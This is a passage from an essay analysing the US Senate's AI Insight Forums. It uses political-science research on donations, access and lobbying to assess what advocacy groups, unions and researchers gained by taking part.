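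In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donations affect access. They worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom were campaign donors, and told a random selection of the offices that the visitors had donated. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. Because the selection was random, this is strong evidence that donations help people get meetings.

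The experiment is weaker evidence about the AI Insight Forums, where the hosts sent the invitations and many guests came from charities, which can't legally give money to candidates. Wealthy donors were certainly among the guests, but so were company heads and famous researchers whom the senators would probably have invited anyway. The experiment also doesn't show whether donors who got meetings changed anyone's mind.

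Hall and Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that once lobbyists have access to lawmakers, they mostly help those who already agree with them, instead of buying votes or persuading opponents. In their mathematical model, a legislator divides limited time and staff among several causes. When a lobby group supplies information, political advice and labour for one cause, pursuing it takes less of the legislator's own time and staff, so the legislator does more for it.

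SCSP fits this description very closely. Its leaders gave sympathetic senators a figure, a schedule and a list of programmes. If Hall and Deardorff are right, SCSP may have had influence even though the hosts already agreed with it, because a busy senator with a ready-made plan may do more than one without. But most of that help had come in the 2021 report. Bajraktari's five-page statement added little to it, and the four senators didn't need a forum to learn about the commission's proposals because they had already worked on them.

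The theory also suggests that groups that wanted licensing could have done the most good by giving Hawley and Blumenthal expert help with the details of the licensing framework they were already trying to turn into law. These groups had few clear allies among the forum hosts, and they could have helped the two senators without being invited to a forum.

### What the groups thought they gained

Recognition was the easiest benefit to see. Public Knowledge announced that its president "testifies before the U.S. Senate's bipartisan AI Insights Forum", although the forum was a private discussion, not a hearing. According to Miller, Bonnie Castillo, who led National Nurses United, explained in a series of online posts why she wanted employers to prove that AI tools are safe for patients. Recognition of the subject itself mattered to Bourgon's institute, MIRI. He found it encouraging that senators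 took the danger seriously enough to discuss probabilities of doom.

The written statements will probably be useful for longer, because anyone can still read what these groups asked for and check it against later bills. Senator Chuck Schumer's office listed the statements for the second forum alphabetically, so EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies AI models, appears among billionaires and chief executives. But the groups didn't control how the hosts presented the statements, and that list left out Tegmark's.

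Contacts are harder to trace. An informal conversation may lead to a useful phone call a year later, and neither side has much reason to publicise it. SCSP already knew all four hosts, so the forums probably helped groups that started with no contacts more than they helped SCSP. No group appears to have published which relationships it gained or what came of them.

Several participants considered the forums a worthwhile first step. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the second forum "an important exercise for Congress", but said the important part would come when senators started writing. Tegmark found it highly productive despite his complaint about existential risk, and wanted Congress to "walk the walk" by passing laws. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute praised the senators for quickly bringing their colleagues up to speed. It also worried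 that the coming election would disrupt the committees' work, a reasonable fear given that Schumer lost his majority that November.

Others were more disappointed. Stuart Russell objected that people at the eighth forum had denied the risk without offering any way to control very capable AI. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, who attended the ninth, complained that enforceable safeguards for civil liberties had "barely taken shape" while security agencies hurried to adopt AI. Damon Hewitt and Janet Haven harshly criticised the roadmap after attending forums. Color of Change went further and contributed to the shadow report, which said the whole process had catered to corporations.

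These critics had helped make that process look balanced. The appendix to the roadmap lists their names a few pages before summaries that report what "participants agreed". There is no sign that the hosts asked them to approve the wording. The appendix also lists Biggs, though the summary of his forum leaves out his objections to the spending. Being listed this way is a bigger problem for a union or civil rights group than for a research institute like MIRI, because the group's members may reasonably ask why its name is on a document that offers them so little.

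Refusing to attend would have avoided that drawback, but it probably wouldn't have achieved more. The AI Now Institute and most of the other groups behind the shadow report didn't take part in the forums and had no obligation to the hosts. They could demand much stronger rules than the senators had proposed, but Congress hasn't passed those either.
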